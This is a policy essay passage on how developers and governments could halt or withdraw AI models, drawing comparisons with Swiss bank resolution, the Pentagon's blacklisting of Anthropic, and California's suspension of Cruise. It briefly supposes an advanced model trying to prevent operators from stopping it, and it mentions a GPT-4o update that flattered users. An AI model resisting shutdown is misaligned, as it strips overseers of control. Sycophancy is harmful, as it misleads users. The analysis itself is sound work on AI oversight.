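A developer's leadership can order a halt alone, so shutting down an AI model is simpler than resolving a Swiss bank, although cloud companies that resell the model also have to switch it off. A halt is harder for a government to order because its officials can disagree. In September the Pentagon had to reaffirm its ban on Anthropic after comments by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, noted that the administration was not entirely aligned. If a model were dangerous, companies could use such a disagreement as a reason to wait.

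The two kinds of halt differ most in how they affect continuity of service. Nobody outside the developer is using a model that is still in training. Once released, even a safe, well-supervised model may be part of a service that a bank or hospital has to keep running. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) recommends that financial firms sort their AI systems by how critical they are and how easily they could be replaced, and separate real fallbacks from "fictional" ones. A bank's plan to return to manual checks is fictional if the bank has dismissed the people who used to do them. The Pentagon's spreadsheets were a real but slow fallback.

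The law is fairly clear when a developer stops its own model. Customers may claim damages, but they would find it hard to force a company to keep selling something it considers dangerous. The law is much less clear when a government orders the shutdown. The American bills that would let officials halt a dangerous model are not yet law, and two courts have disagreed about the order against Anthropic.

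Developers have plenty of practice with the technical part of stopping a model. While training Llama 3, Meta's engineers counted 466 interruptions in 54 days, mostly because of faulty equipment, and restarted from saved copies each time. Routine retirements give similar practice in withdrawing a model. But deciding to stop a profitable model for safety reasons, under pressure from the board, the largest customers and perhaps a government, is different, and the safety frameworks do not require developers to rehearse that decision.

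The last condition is the hardest for developers to meet. FINMA would not have lost its own money by converting Credit Suisse's bonds, but an AI company that halts a model bears most of the cost itself, while the benefit goes mainly to people who would otherwise have been harmed. A government might order a halt too easily, because the company would bear the cost.

Halting a training run therefore does at least as well as withdrawing a model on five of the six conditions, but that does not make it more likely, because the conditions are not equally important. Credit Suisse's plan probably went unused because there was a tempting alternative, and halting a training run has the most tempting alternative. The evidence so far fits a modest prediction that developers will accept short delays and resist long ones. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve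 security. It is less clear whether a company would give up a model for a year while its competitors continued. Anthropic removed its promise to pause alone partly because it thought a lone pause would achieve little.

All of this also assumes that operators can still stop the system, which an advanced model might try to prevent.

### Would dependence block every halt?

A pessimist can point out that the people who depend on a system can stop a shutdown by delaying it until the decider gives in. OpenAI's employees did this in five days. Pentagon staff tried it too, although Hegseth could dismiss them and one official said people were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this". Customers outside the government would have nothing to fear from objecting.

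A pessimist can also cite the federal appeals court ruling of 25 September 2026, which upheld Hegseth's designation of Anthropic by two votes to one. The majority accepted the concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The government was treating a supplier's ability to stop its model as a danger in itself. A developer that wants military contracts now has a reason to promise that its model will not stop, and that promise is hard to reconcile with a plan for stopping it.

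Dependence on an AI system does not always prevent a shutdown. The Pentagon replaced Claude during a war, against the wishes of many users, although dependence made the halt slower and more expensive. Italy and California also got companies to comply immediately, even though those companies lost business.

But the Pentagon could switch because other suppliers were ready. If researchers found a dangerous fault in one company's model, its customers could switch too. If the fault came from a training method that all the leading companies use, there would be no safe supplier to switch to, and the government would have to accept the danger or do without the strongest models. Switzerland would have the same problem if UBS failed, because UBS has no domestic buyer. The pessimist's case is therefore strongest for an industry-wide halt, which would also matter most if the danger were widespread.

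### Triggers in law, and drills

Cruise is the optimist's best example. California's permit rules let the authority in charge suspend a permit at once if it found an unreasonable risk. It suspended Cruise's permit 22 days after the accident, and nobody had to write an emergency decree or persuade a board of directors. If AI developers needed a permit to run their most powerful models, a regulator could suspend it in the same way, and regular drills would make the step familiar before it was needed.

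However, FINMA also had the legal power, a finished order and a rehearsal, and it still did not use its resolution plan. A legal power allows an authority to act but does not oblige it to. California's regulators could use theirs without much disruption because passengers could take another car.

A law could go further and require a halt when a test produces a certain result. This would reduce the temptation to wait, but only if the test produces clearer results than Anthropic's quick biology tests did. A company that knows a test result will automatically stop its business also has a strong reason to dispute the test or avoid running it. Automatically requiring the company to pause for a fixed time and call in outside examiners seems safer than an automatic shutdown.

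Drills can also wrongly teach participants that a plan is useless. Fortune (2014) described a simulated banking crisis in which the former Treasury Secretary Larry Summers played the Treasury Secretary. Summers told the other players to take out the failing bank's living will, its prepared plan for being wound up, and throw it away because it would not help. The magazine argued that such plans are still worth having because they show how painful a failure would be. The drill may also have been useful, since a planner who learns in an exercise that the decision-maker has no faith in the plan can still improve it. FINMA learned how strong the doubts were during the weekend of an actual crisis.

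Laws and drills probably make someone more likely to use a shutdown plan, provided that the people who would give the order take part in the drills and the law makes somebody responsible for keeping vital customers supplied. If nobody has that responsibility, a regulator might have the power to stop a model that a thousand hospitals are using but no safe way to do it.

### Going back to the previous model

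Some of these difficulties may not apply to AI. The Swiss authorities could not restore Credit Suisse to what it had been in 2015, before its customers lost faith in it, but an AI developer can do something similar by returning to an earlier version of a model. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. Three days later OpenAI began restoring the previous version, and most users could carry on as before.

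Unlike a depositor in a bank run, a customer who hears that a developer may withdraw a model gains little by leaving first, because the older version will still be available next week. The older version can run on the chips the withdrawn model was using, so customers do not have to compete for spare capacity elsewhere. When only one model is faulty, this is a strong argument that the banking analogy exaggerates the problem.

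It is weaker in other cases. The older model may share the fault, especially if the developer discovers the fault late, or it may be too weak for work that customers have built around the new one. Scientific American pointed out that every model fails in its own ways, which operators learn over months of use. A hospital that moves to an unfamiliar model during an emergency will not know which of the model's answers to check. The events of August 2025 show that users may also object to any change, even one to a model that the developer considers better.

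An earlier version of a model is also no use if the company has run out of money, since every version needs chips and electricity. Credit Suisse is quite a good comparison in that case, and also when the problem is the developer itself rather than one of its models, as the Pentagon believed about Anthropic.

The argument from earlier versions therefore works best for the most common and least frightening kind of failure. It suggests keeping the previous model running for vital customers until the new one has proved reliable, which is a cheap precaution. A developer with a good older version also has less excuse for refusing to withdraw a faulty model, because it cannot claim that its customers would be left with nothing.

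### When the halt is the mistake

A power to stop AI systems can also do harm, and the order against Anthropic may be an example. On 27 August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one of the two designations. She found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the measure "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Under her ruling, the Pentagon could still stop using Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*), but it could not use its powers to punish the company for refusing its terms. Four weeks later the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, which rests on a different law, and rejected the claim of retaliation.

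After almost seven months, two courts had reached opposite conclusions about the motive for the ban. Anthropic says the designation lost it billions of dollars in business. If the ban was unjustified, Pentagon staff wasted months rebuilding their tools, and neither ruling can undo that. Safety laws that let a minister halt a model would give future governments a similar power and a better-sounding reason for using it.

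Unnecessary halts would more often be honest mistakes than abuses of power. Suppose that halting a model does society 1 unit of harm, and that letting a dangerous model run does 50. A halt is then worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above 2 percent, since 2 percent of 50 is 1. But an authority that halts models with a 2 percent chance of being dangerous will, on average, stop 49 harmless models for every dangerous one. Each halt would be reasonable at the time, but nearly all of them would look foolish afterwards. Companies would complain, ministers would become more reluctant to act, and later warnings might get less attention.

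Making halts less harmful helps, but it doesn't remove the problem. If a good older model reduces the harm a halt does from 1 to 0.2, the authority should act at a danger of 0.4 percent, and would then be wrong even more often. The total harm from false alarms could still fall, because each one would do less damage. A government that wants to act early therefore has to tell people in advance that most halts will prove unnecessary.

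An AI shutdown is easier to reverse than a bank resolution. A Swiss bank resolution stands even if an appeal succeeds, because nobody could put the old bank back together. A developer can resume a training run from a saved copy or put a model back on sale within hours. A law could therefore let an official halt a model on fairly weak evidence, provided that the order expires after a few weeks unless independent examiners confirm the danger, and that a judge can lift it sooner. These limits would also make the power harder to use as a punishment. Customers who cannot manage even a few weeks without the model would still need a replacement that works on the first day.
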